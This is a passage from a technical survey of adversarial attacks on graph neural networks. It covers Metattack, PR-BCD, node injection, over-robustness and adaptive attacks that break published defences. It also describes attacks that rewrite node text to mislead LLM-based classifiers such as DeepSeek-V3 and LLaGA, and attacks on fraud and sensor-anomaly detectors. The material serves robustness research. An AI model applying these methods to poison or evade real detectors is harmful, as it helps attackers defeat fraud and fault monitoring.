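Here $a_{uv}$ is the entry of $A$ for nodes $u$ and $v$, so the factor in front reverses the sign for existing links, which the attacker can only remove. Metattack flips the highest-scoring pair that passes the tests, retrains from random weights, and repeats until it has used up the budget. It trains Nettack's simplified two-layer GCN for 100 steps each time, so 399 changes take 399 training runs.

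### Attacking without the test labels

The attacker wants to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes, but can't compute that loss without their labels. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. One was the loss on the training nodes, because a model that fails on its own training data will probably fail on other data too. The other was self-training, in which the attacker trains a model on the clean graph and uses its predictions as the missing labels when computing $L_{\text{atk}}$. The training inside the attack still uses only the real labels.

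Knowing the true labels gave the attacker no consistent advantage over guessing them. With 5% of links changed, guessed labels brought a GCN's accuracy down to 75.5% on Cora-ML and 65.4% on Citeseer, compared with 79.0% and 65.8% when the attacker knew every label. On PolBlogs the true labels worked better, lowering accuracy to 74.4%, compared with 77.5% for guesses.

The table gives the GCN's accuracy (in per cent) on the unlabelled nodes after training on the altered graph. DICE is a simple baseline that has access to all the labels and randomly removes links within classes and adds links between classes.

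| Attack | Links changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.4 | 71.5 | 93.6 |
| DICE | 5% | 82.0 | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| Gradient with trained weights held fixed | 5% | 82.8 | 71.7 | 92.2 |
| Metattack, training loss | 5% | 78.0 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
| Metattack, guessed labels | 1% | 83.0 | 70.8 | 88.6 |
| Metattack, guessed labels | 5% | 75.5 | 65.4 | 77.5 |
| Metattack, guessed labels | 10% | 65.5 | 61.4 | 73.9 |

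Changing 1% of the edges barely reduced accuracy on the citation graphs. Changing 5% made the GCN on Citeseer less accurate than a plain logistic regression that ignores the links. The attack transferred unevenly to DeepWalk. It lowered DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs from 94.7% to 41.0%, worse than guessing between the two classes, but did not lower it at all on Citeseer, where DICE reduced it by about four points.

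Metattack does most of its harm by corrupting the weights a model learns in training. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML and tested models on both the clean and poisoned graphs. A model trained on the clean graph scored 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one, so the same changes would have done little as an evasion attack, which alters the graph after training. A model trained on the poisoned graph scored only 0.52 on the clean one.

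The reason these links do so much damage is less clear. About 71% of the changes added a link between classes and 15% removed one within a class, as homophily would suggest. But DICE makes only those two kinds of change and does far less harm. Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack was slightly more likely to join nodes that were far apart and had few links, but they did not settle the question.

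The attack also needs access to most of the graph. When the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes and changed 10% of the links, the GCN's accuracy fell to 78.8% on Cora-ML and stayed almost the same on Citeseer. Allowing Metattack to change words as well as links made it slightly weaker on Citeseer, where accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 61.4% when it changed only links. A perfect search would have ignored the words if changing them didn't help, so the greedy search must have used part of its budget on less effective changes.

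### From single flips to probabilities

A greedy attack cannot undo a bad change. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoided this by adapting projected gradient descent to links. They gave every pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair, and updated all these probabilities together along the gradient, so one that rises early can fall later.

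After each step, the attacker has to bring the probabilities back within the budget $\Delta$. The nearest allowed point has a simple form:

$$s_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,b_i-\mu)\big)$$

Here $b_i$ is the value after the gradient step. If clipping to the range from 0 to 1 already satisfies the budget, $\mu$ is zero. Otherwise the program searches for the $\mu$ that makes the $s_i$ add up to $\Delta$. With a budget of one link and values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, $\mu$ is about 0.27 and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. Finally, the attacker flips each pair with its probability, repeats this random draw several times, and keeps the most damaging result within the budget.

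Gradients can give a poor estimate of the effect of adding or removing a whole link, as they sometimes did in the tests of Nettack. Changing links in small steps reduces this error because the attacker recomputes the gradient as each link gradually appears or fades. Xu and colleagues reported that their attack beat the best earlier ones at the same budget, and *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes solvers of this kind as much better than greedy search. To attack models that retrain, Xu and colleagues alternated between a step that improves the model's weights and a step that worsens the links, which takes less computation than differentiating through a whole training run. Mujkanovic and colleagues later combined link probabilities with meta-gradients in an attack called Meta-PGD.

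### Graphs with millions of nodes

All these methods store a number for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put Metattack's limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. A graph of 2.5 million nodes has about three trillion pairs, so storing a four-byte number for each would take about 12 terabytes.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues avoided this in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). The method works on a random block of pairs and treats all other probabilities as zero. After each gradient step and projection, it discards the pairs whose probability has dropped to zero and draws new ones. If more than half the block remains, it also discards the pairs with the lowest probabilities, so that at least half is always new. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing pairs and fine-tunes the ones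 it has. Memory use depends on block size instead of the square of the number of nodes.

Most pairs of nodes never enter a block. When Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PR-BCD on a citation graph of 169,000 papers, they used blocks of a million pairs for 200 rounds, which can cover at most about 1.4% of the 14 billion possible pairs. This works because an attacker needs only enough good links, not the best ones. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found PR-BCD about as strong as the full method over a wide range of block sizes, though block size mattered more on larger graphs. They attacked whole graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes and single nodes in a graph of 111 million.

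They also found that the usual attack loss wastes much of a shared budget. Suppose the model gives a node's correct class a probability of 0.01, so it already gets the node wrong. Pushing that down to 0.001 raises the cross-entropy by 2.3 and changes no prediction. Pushing another node's correct class from 0.55 to 0.45 in a two-class problem flips the prediction but raises the cross-entropy by only 0.2. An attack that maximises the average therefore concentrates on nodes that are already lost. Geisler and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with

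$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the raw score of class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class. This curve is steep where the two scores are close and flat where the node is clearly right or clearly wrong. Better losses could double the strength of the attack.

PR-BCD, as described, is an evasion attack. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies the same sampling to poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues mention that an attacker could save computation by running an evasion attack and training the victim on the altered graph. But Metattack's most damaging links did little harm to a model that had already been trained, so the best links for one kind of attack may be poor for the other.

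### Adding fake nodes

Real attackers seldom control existing links. A spammer can't end a friendship between two strangers, but can open new accounts and connect them to people. In a node-injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and connections, without changing the existing nodes or the links between them. Sun, Wang and colleagues trained such an attack by reinforcement learning in 2020.

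An invented node has no original features to stay close to, so the attacker can choose whatever numbers do the most harm. If the features come from text, however, someone has to write a text that produces those numbers. WTGIA, an attack from 2024, uses a language model to write it, and the attack becomes weaker as the text becomes more readable. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested WTGIA against models it had no access to. Twenty fake papers in Cora lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 85.5% to 83.9%. On a graph of 54,025 Amazon products, 166 fake nodes lowered the accuracy of another network, GIN, from 85.3% to 68.4%. GIN adds up the features of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, which probably gives an extreme neighbour more influence. The fake nodes also visibly disturbed the graph's homophily, which a defender could look for.

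### Graphs whose nodes carry text

In most of the graphs in this research, the nodes are papers or products, which come with text. Older models reduce each text to word counts. Newer ones either use a language model to turn the text into node features for a GNN or have the language model classify the nodes itself. An attacker can then change either the links or the text, and three recent studies disagree about which does more harm.

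In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight text encoders with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). They trained the resulting 24 models on Cora, PubMed, and samples of about 12,000 Amazon products and 13,000 computer-science papers from 2023 or later. Metattack changed 5% or 20% of the links. Separate attacks edited the training texts by adding typos, swapping words or paraphrasing, while trying to preserve the meaning.

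Text features from some language models made GCNs more accurate under attack. With 20% of PubMed's links changed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 74.1% with word statistics and from 93.1% to 84.7% with features from E5-Large, a small text encoder. With features from LLaMA-2, the GCN ended at 73.1%, slightly below the result with word statistics. Some encoders may have seen the older datasets during their own training, but when Ma and colleagues deliberately leaked test data to E5-Large, accuracy rose while the proportion lost under attack stayed about the same.

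Metattack did less damage in Ma and colleagues' experiment than in the original paper. Changing 20% of Cora's links lowered the accuracy of a GCN using word counts by 6.4 points, whereas changing 10% of Cora-ML's links had lowered accuracy by 17.9 points in the original paper. The two graphs are different versions of the Cora data, and Ma and colleagues ran the attack from a software toolbox, but it isn't clear that these differences explain the whole gap.

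Ma and colleagues conclude that text attacks are much weaker than link attacks. This holds for most of their GCNs, but text attacks did more damage to GraphSAGE with the stronger encoders. On PubMed, GraphSAGE with E5-Large lost 0.2 points under Metattack and 5.3 when the training texts were paraphrased. Combining the attacks usually did the most harm. The GCN with E5-Large on PubMed scored 84.7% under Metattack alone and 77.1% when paraphrases were added.

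Chen and colleagues' own attack, BadGraph, is an evasion attack that uses a language model and needs no access to the victim model. For each target, a program finds the five nodes least similar to it. The language model, DeepSeek-V3, removes the target's link to its most closely related neighbour and adds a link to the least related of the five. It then picks a keyword that indicates the new neighbour's class and rewrites the target's title to include it. The budget is two link changes and one new title per target.

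The attacked models were GNNs and two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B. The language models classified each node from a written description of it and its surroundings. Changing the text harmed DeepSeek-V3 far more than changing the links. On Cora, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 67.0% when only the links changed, to 25.6% when only the titles changed, and to 17.0% when both did. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, it fell from 64.6% to 55.6%, 44.3% and 22.9%, respectively. Averaged over the GNNs, link changes did more harm in six of the nine combinations of dataset and text encoder, text changes did more in two, and one was a tie.

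In the text results, a model that changes its answer may not be making a mistake. Chen and colleagues asked for a new title that fits the other class, and the title was the only text they used for papers. For example, a paper on blind signal separation could get a title about genetic programming.

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *TrustGLM*, tested three systems that feed graph information into a language model: LLaGA, GraphPrompter and GraphTranslator. They also attacked after training. Their text attacks replaced words with near-synonyms and queried the system until its answer changed. To attack the links, they computed Nettack and PR-BCD attacks on a separate GCN and applied the resulting changes to the three systems. They concluded that text attacks do the most damage. GraphPrompter's results support this, but link attacks hurt LLaGA more than text attacks did on three of the four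 datasets. GraphTranslator scored below 25% on three datasets before any attack, so its results are weak evidence. The systems could also fail when the graph and text were unchanged. Adding irrelevant categories to the list of possible answers cut GraphPrompter's accuracy on one set of Amazon products from 78.3% to 20.9%.

The table compares accuracies (in per cent) from the three studies. For the link attack, Ma and colleagues used Metattack at 20%, Chen and colleagues made two changes per target, and Zhang, Sheng and colleagues used Nettack.

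| Study | Model and dataset | No attack | Links changed | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GCN with word counts, Cora | 81.0 | **74.6** | 80.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | GCN with E5-Large, PubMed | 93.1 | **84.7** | 88.7 |
| Ma and colleagues | GraphSAGE with E5-Large, PubMed | 94.1 | 93.9 | **88.8** |
| Chen and colleagues | GCN with a sentence encoder, Cora | 87.1 | **78.1** | 80.2 |
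| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, Cora | 71.9 | 67.0 | **25.6** |
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | LLaGA, Cora | 87.8 | 50.0 | **46.7** |
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | LLaGA, Amazon products | 73.1 | **30.2** | 45.7 |
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7 | 60.5 | **41.5** |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each model uses its input. A GCN mixes a node's text with its neighbours' texts, which dilutes a change to one text and lets false links do harm. GraphSAGE keeps the node's own text separate from its neighbours', and DeepSeek-V3 reads the title directly, so both depend more on the text.

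The studies also changed different texts. Ma and colleagues edited only the training texts, not the texts of the nodes that the model had to classify. Chen and colleagues rewrote the title that the model was classifying. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues kept editing the target's text until the model gave a different answer. Their comparison also favours text attacks because these could query the victim model, while their link attacks came from a different model.

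The budgets for link attacks and text attacks have no common unit. In Ma and colleagues' test on Cora, the link attack could make over 1,000 changes across the whole graph, while the text attack could alter only about 270 training papers. Chen and colleagues allowed two link changes per target but let the attacker rewrite the whole title.

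## When changing links changes the right answer

An altered input is adversarial only if the right answer stays the same, which nobody can check by eye in a large graph. The usual budgets may allow enough changes to alter the right answer. Nettack's budget of $d+2$, for instance, is enough to replace both citations of a paper that has only two. Dai and colleagues had limited their attack to one deletion because of this problem, but most researchers only counted changed links. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such changes alter the right answer.

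### Graphs with known right answers

The researchers generated artificial graphs using a known random process, the contextual stochastic block model. Each node has an equal chance of being in class A or class B, and its 21 features are drawn from a bell curve around its class average. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, this gives each node about four links, three of them within its own class, much as in Cora. The researchers varied $K$, the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. At $K=0.1$ the features are almost useless for telling the classes apart, and at $K=5$ they are nearly sufficient on their own.

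Anyone who knows the recipe can work out the best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier. It picks the more probable class given the node's features, its links and the classes of the other nodes. For a node with features $x$, $a$ neighbours in class A and $b$ in class B, the log-odds are roughly

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\approx 2\mu\cdot x+(a-b)\ln\frac{0.63}{0.15}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of class A, $-\mu$ is the average of class B, and the features have a standard deviation of 1. Each neighbour therefore multiplies the odds by about 4.2. Suppose a node has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, and its features favour neither class. The odds are about 18 to 1 for class A. Two new links to class B make the odds even, and a third makes them 4.2 to 1 for class B. Nettack's budget for this node would be six changes.

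On average, the features add $K^2/2$ to the log-odds of the correct class. That is about as much as a third of a neighbour adds when $K=1$, and about as much as three neighbours add when $K=3$.

Gosch and colleagues used the Bayes classifier as a reference classifier, counting its answer as the right one. They proved that linking a node to one in the other class shifts the classifier's odds exactly as much as cutting a link to one in its own class, and that no other change to a link shifts them more. For each value of $K$, they added 1,000 new nodes, one at a time, to each of ten graphs, and linked every new node to nodes of the other class until the budget ran out. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of nodes whose right answer changed.

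| $K$ | Bayes accuracy, features only | Bayes accuracy, features and links | 1 change | 2 changes | As many changes as links | Links + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

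Where the links carry much of the information, an attacker with Nettack's budget can change the right answer for almost every node. When Nettack chose the changes and used the whole budget, the right answer changed for 90.1% of nodes at $K=1$. Nettack's successes can still be genuine, since an attack that works after one or two changes may well leave the right answer the same. But a model that kept its original predictions under the full budget would be wrong about most of these nodes.

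### Over-robustness

Let $f$ be the model under test and $g$ the reference classifier, and suppose they agree about node $v$ in the clean graph $G$. An altered graph $G'$ is adversarial if only the model's answer changes:

$$f(G)_v=g(G)_v=g(G')_v\neq f(G')_v$$

Gosch and colleagues call the opposite failure over-robustness. The right answer changes and the model keeps its old one:

$$f(G)_v=g(G)_v=f(G')_v\neq g(G')_v$$

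An ordinary robustness test counts over-robustness as a success. Overstability in reading systems is a different failure, because there the right answer stays the same. Over-robustness can matter in practice. For example, if someone hijacks an honest person's social media account and uses it maliciously, the account's new links should change its classification.

To measure over-robustness, the researchers counted how many links could change without changing the model's prediction for each node, relative to the node's number of links. They then repeated the count, stopping once the right answer changed. If the prediction stays the same through four changes but the right answer stays the same through only two, half of the measured robustness is over-robustness. A network that ignores links never changes its prediction when they change, so it shows how large the figure can get.

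The table gives results at $K=0.5$ with a budget equal to the target node's number of links. The lookalike attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features most resemble its own. Label propagation classifies a node using its neighbours' known labels.

| Model | Accuracy without attack (%) | Over-robust share, lookalike attack (%) | Over-robust share, Nettack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
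| Network that ignores links | 57.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 |
| GCN | 71.5 | 30.3 | 11.4 |
| GAT | 77.6 | 29.2 | 15.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 70.6 | 32.3 | 17.7 |
| Label propagation | 89.2 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 |

All six GNNs in the study were over-robust, and under the lookalike attack they were nearly as over-robust as the network that ignores links. This is probably because the Bayes classifier uses the known classes of a node's neighbours, while a GNN receives only their features when it makes a prediction. A neighbour from class B with features typical of class A therefore makes the GNN more likely to predict class A.

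Label propagation supplies the missing information. It starts from a table $Y$ of known labels and repeatedly averages label scores over neighbours:

$$F^{t}=\alpha D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)Y$$

Here $A$ is the table of links, $D$ holds each node's number of links, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the neighbours get. In the combined model, the GNN's predictions fill the rows of $Y$ for nodes without a known label. At $K=0.5$, this combination made the GCN less over-robust and raised its accuracy by almost 15 points.

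The choice of attack strongly affects these measurements. When the attacker added random links to the other class, label propagation looked like the least robust method. After the researchers corrected for changes in the right answer, it was the most robust at $K=0.5$ and below. Strong attacks such as Nettack produced nearly the same ranking of models with or without the correction, because they usually flip a prediction before the right answer changes.

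Gosch and colleagues also proved that a model can be robust without losing accuracy when it classifies a newly added node. This follows almost directly from the definitions when the Bayes classifier is the reference. The Bayes classifier is the most accurate classifier and also defines the right answers, so by this standard it can't be fooled or over-robust.

### Real graphs

The process that generated Cora-ML is unknown, so its Bayes classifier can't be computed. Gosch and colleagues instead linked correctly classified papers to similar papers from one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that started with one link, this took a median of more than ten added links. On the artificial graphs where links mattered, the right answer rarely stayed the same after more link changes than the node had links. They therefore conjectured that the GCN's most robust predictions on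 Cora-ML are over-robust. Adding label propagation sharply reduced the number of these predictions and left accuracy about the same, at 86.7% compared with 87.1% without it. Results were similar on four other citation graphs.

This is suggestive, but a paper's words may indicate its class better than the artificial features did. At $K=5$ a node's features count as much as almost nine neighbours on average, so a prediction could remain correct after many false links are added. The comparison can't distinguish a GCN that wrongly ignores new links from one that rightly relies on the words.

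Whether the right answer changes at all is also debatable. In the artificial graphs, the coin toss fixes a node's class before any links exist, so an attacker who adds links later changes the best guess from the graph but not the class itself. Likewise, a paper on genetic algorithms is still about genetic algorithms after someone adds false citations to a database. So the boundary that Gosch and colleagues measured limits what one can expect of a classifier that has only the altered graph, but an attacker who crosses it can still do harm.

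### Do statistical tests protect the right answer?

Nettack's degree test does not stop an attack from changing the right answer. An attacker can take one link between two class A nodes and another between two class B nodes, and swap their ends so that each link joins an A to a B. Every node keeps its number of links, so the degree distribution is unchanged, but all four nodes have lost a neighbour from their own class and gained one from the other. The attacker can repeat this until most links join different classes. Swapping only between nodes with matching degrees also preserves the statistic that Li and colleagues used to measure how visible an attack is. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its degree test on artificial graphs with a power-law degree distribution, and found almost no difference in over-robustness.

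Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proposed preserving homophily instead. They scored each node $u$ by how closely its features match those of its neighbours:

$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\;\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big)$$

An attack passes if the distribution of these homophily scores stays close to the original. The test works well against injected nodes, whose features an attacker tends to push to extremes, but much less well against changed links, which barely move the distribution. The lookalike attack gets around the test because it picks neighbours with similar features but a different class. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), attacks that connected fake-news graphs to other real users caused no significant shift towards lower homophily even at a budget of 25%, and for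 most models a larger budget raised homophily. The paper treats this as evidence that the attacks are unnoticeable, but it could equally mean that the test is too lax.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, went back to the Bayes classifier and used it to check attacks on artificial graphs with $K=0.5$. Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 72.4% to 65.3%. But the share of nodes that the Bayes classifier got right also fell, from 92.4% to 81.0%, so the attack may owe much of its success to changed answers. (The two groups of nodes need not overlap.)

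Their own attack is designed to avoid this. It blends each node's internal representation in a surrogate GCN with those of other nodes in its class, choosing the blend that most increases the loss. It then searches for link changes that reproduce the result. Blending within a class is meant to preserve what its members have in common. The attack lowered the GCN's accuracy to 58.6%, while the Bayes classifier still got 90.3% of nodes right, so there are many truly adversarial link changes, at least on these graphs. On Cora, the same attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.3% to 64.6% by changing 10% of the links, but there is no way to check how many of the right answers stayed the same.

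A simpler remedy is to limit the changes at each node. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that attacks on whole graphs are often allowed more than 100 times as many changes as the average node has links, with no restriction on where those changes are made. Their attack, LR-BCD, extends PR-BCD. It ranks the candidate changes by probability and accepts each one only if both of the nodes involved stay within their own limits. Without such limits, a model trained on attacked graphs learns to almost ignore the links, which is an extreme form of over-robustness. *EvA* (2025), which uses an evolutionary method to search for attacks, adopts similar limits because a node's number of links can more than double when only the total number of changes is limited. Limits at each node reduce the problem but don't remove it. At $K=1$, two changes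 were enough to alter the right answer for a quarter of the nodes.

### What real attackers can change

Researchers turned to node injection because few attackers can rewrite existing links, and the same objection applies to these budgets. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls such changes impractical, and Chen, Yang and colleagues say they are often prohibitively expensive. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, concludes that robustness matters more in some fields than in others. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) argues that nobody could plausibly corrupt 20% of a city's sensors. A realistic attacker controls a few sensors, has readings from only part of the network and wants a local effect, such as a longer predicted travel time on a rival's route.

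One reply is that attackers who can't change existing links may do just as much damage by adding nodes. Chen, Yang and colleagues proved this for a simplified GNN without defences. The attacker adds a node linked to both $u$ and $v$ instead of a false link between them. The attacker chooses the node's features to have the same effect on $u$ as the false link would, then adjusts them to do more harm. This adjustment also makes the new node less like $u$ and so easier for a defender to spot.

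Other attacks work within tighter limits. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) injects nodes into the graphs that fraud detectors use, with a budget proportional to the targets' number of links and a cap on how well connected the fake nodes may be. The attack in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) cannot touch the target sensor and has a strict budget for the rest. It still misled the detector by altering readings from sensors whose data correlate with the target's, so securing only the most important sensor gave no protection.

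In these applications, there is also little doubt that the right answer stays the same after an attack. False readings do not change whether a machine is faulty, and fake accounts do not change whether an account belongs to a fraud gang.

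## Graph defences tested by attackers who know them

Many of the dozens of defences proposed for graph neural networks started from an observation about one particular attack. Nettack, for instance, tends to link nodes with dissimilar features, so a defender can delete links between dissimilar nodes. But an attacker who knows about this defence can link the target to similar nodes instead. Work on image defences had already shown how much that knowledge matters. Yet Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 graph defences from major conferences and journals and found that almost none had been tested against such an attacker. The usual test was to compute an attack on an undefended GCN and transfer it to the defended model.

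They sorted the 49 defences by approach and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited of each kind. They chose the seven before running any experiments, to avoid picking easy targets.

### How the seven defences work

Before training, Jaccard-GCN scores each link by dividing the number of words that both nodes contain by the number that at least one contains. It deletes links that score no higher than a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it deletes only links between nodes that share no words.

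SVD-GCN also cleans the graph first, but it looks at the links instead of the words. Any table of links $A$ equals a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, and SVD-GCN keeps only the $r$ strongest:

$$A=\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top\;\approx\;\sum_{k\le r}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$, and the lists $u_k$ and $v_k$ give each node's part in it. The result is a low-rank approximation of the graph. Nettack's false links mostly affect the weak patterns, so dropping those patterns should remove the links.

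ProGNN learns a cleaner graph while it trains a GCN. It starts from the table it receives, $A$, and alternates between improving the GCN's weights $\theta$ and adjusting a new table $S$ to reduce

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta;S)+\beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2+\frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\Big\|\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|^2+\beta_3\|S\|_*+\beta_4\|S\|_1$$

The $\beta_1$ term keeps $S$ close to the original graph, and the $\beta_2$ term penalises links between nodes with different features. The $\beta_3$ term favours a few strong patterns, as in SVD-GCN, and the $\beta_4$ term favours fewer links.

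GNNGuard filters links before each layer of the neural network, using the cosine similarity between the linked nodes' current representations. It drops links that score below 0.1 and gives the remaining links more weight if their nodes are more similar. It also carries over part of the weights from the previous layer so that the graph does not change abruptly between layers.

RGCN represents each hidden feature of a node as a bell curve with a mean and a variance, instead of as a single number. A feature with variance $v$ gets the weight $e^{-\gamma v}$, so uncertain features have less influence on the node's neighbours.

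During training, GRAND blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes, averages the remaining features over several steps through the graph, and passes the result to an ordinary network. It repeats this several times with different random choices and trains the network to give the same answer each time, which discourages it from relying on a few neighbours.

Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median. If four neighbours have the values 1, 1, 2 and −20, their average is −4 but their median is 1, so one extreme neighbour has little effect on the median. An exact median is awkward to train with, so the model computes each neighbour's distance $c_j$ from the median and multiplies that neighbour's usual weight by a factor proportional to $e^{-c_j/(T\sqrt{d})}$, where $d$ is the number of features. A small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the neighbours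 closest to the median, while a large $T$ makes the result close to the ordinary average.

### Training on attacked graphs

None of the seven defences uses adversarial training, the most dependable defence for images. On graphs, the trainer looks for the most harmful changes to links, rather than pixels, within the budget. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main variants, one that perturbs the nodes' features or hidden representations during training and one that adds false links.

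Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their tests, partly because it needs a clean graph. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, adversarial training will generate attacks around the poisoned version and train the model to keep its predictions there, which could reinforce the poisoning. An adaptive poisoning attack would also take a lot of computation, since the attacker would have to trace gradients through all the attacks run during training. The gains reported in earlier work also came from additional techniques, such as self-training on the model's own predictions for unlabelled nodes.

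The usual setting for node classification makes evasion tests of adversarial training hard to interpret. The model is trained on the whole clean graph, including the nodes it will later classify, so it could resist every later change by memorising that graph. This would not help it classify a new node. Training can also go wrong when there is no limit on how much an attacker can change at each node, as with the models that learned to almost ignore the links. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues reported that adversarial training could match or beat other defences once they had corrected these problems and used more flexible networks.

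### Designing an attack for each defence

In the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, the attacker knew the model, its parameters, the data and every part of the defence. They usually began by running a gradient attack directly on the defended model. If a component blocked the gradient or made it unstable, they replaced it during the search with one that gave usable gradients. They then tested the resulting graph on the unmodified defence.

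Some defences took little work to break. Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour, because the attacker only has to avoid links that the filter would delete. With a threshold of zero, a false link gets through if the two nodes share a single word. The successful attacks on Jaccard-GCN joined nodes of different classes just as often as attacks on an undefended GCN did, so the filter did not keep out the harmful links.

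GNNGuard's filter blocks the gradient for any link below the similarity threshold, so the attackers moved the filtering step to a point in the computation where the gradient could still pass. They also raised the constant that prevents division by zero, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, because dividing by tiny numbers made the gradients unreliable.

ProGNN was much harder to attack. The changes PGD found worked only if the victim started training from the same random weights as the attacker's copy. The researchers therefore trained several copies from different starting weights and used one at random at each step of the attack.

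Meta-PGD, an attack that poisons whole graphs, updates link probabilities as PGD does but, like Metattack, computes gradients through the training process. It was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case.

Meta-PGD can stall if it starts from the clean graph. Against GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, it worked well only when it started from changes to the graph that had already worked against ProGNN. Changes found on a plain GCN were not a good enough starting point.

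The most effective attack on single nodes was usually a brute-force search that is greedy, like Nettack, but runs the defended model itself to score every possible change to a link at the target or one of its neighbours. A defence cannot stop this search by hiding its gradients, because the search doesn't use them.

### How SVD-GCN broke

SVD-GCN resisted Nettack well because Nettack used up its allowed changes on links that the low-rank approximation then removed. An ordinary gradient attack also did poorly, because small changes to the graph can greatly alter the singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$, which makes the gradient unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved both problems by estimating which false links would survive the approximation.

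They noticed that each strong pattern involves only a few nodes to any large degree, most likely the best-connected ones. The approximation preserves changes at those nodes and removes most changes elsewhere. To measure this, they computed

$$P=\sum_{k\le r}v_kv_k^\top,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj})$$

where $P_{ii}$ is close to 1 if the approximation preserves changes at node $i$ and close to 0 if it removes them. For changes $\delta A$ to the table of links, they then replaced the defence's clean-up step with

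$$\mathrm{LowRank}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LowRank}(A)+\delta A\circ W$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The attacker computes the low-rank version of the clean graph and the weights $W$ only once, and what remains has a simple, stable gradient. The same weights also work with Nettack, which can add $\log W_{ij}$ to a link's score and so avoid links that the defence would remove.

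The weakness shows in an invented graph where one hub is linked to nine other nodes and the remaining nodes form separate pairs. If the defence keeps the two strongest patterns, it preserves all the hub's links and erases the link within every pair. For the hub, $P_{ii}=1$, and for a node in a pair, $P_{ii}=0$. A false link between nodes from two different pairs has weight 0 and disappears. A false link from a paired node to the hub has weight 0.5. Even that is an underestimate, because the link fits the hub's pattern and the low-rank version of the altered graph contains it at about 1.1 times its original strength. The defence therefore keeps this false link but erases the real one between the paired node and its partner.

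The successful attacks on real graphs also linked nodes to hubs. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML, about 100, reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, which did less damage even though it could add fractional links throughout the graph. The idea behind the defence was also doubtful, since Mujkanovic and colleagues found that effective attacks on an ordinary GCN can change the strong patterns too.

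### What was left of the defences

A defence may do well at one budget and badly at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness over a range of budgets. At each budget $b$, they took the lowest accuracy that any attack had achieved, $c(b)$. For attacks on whole graphs, they then computed the area

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

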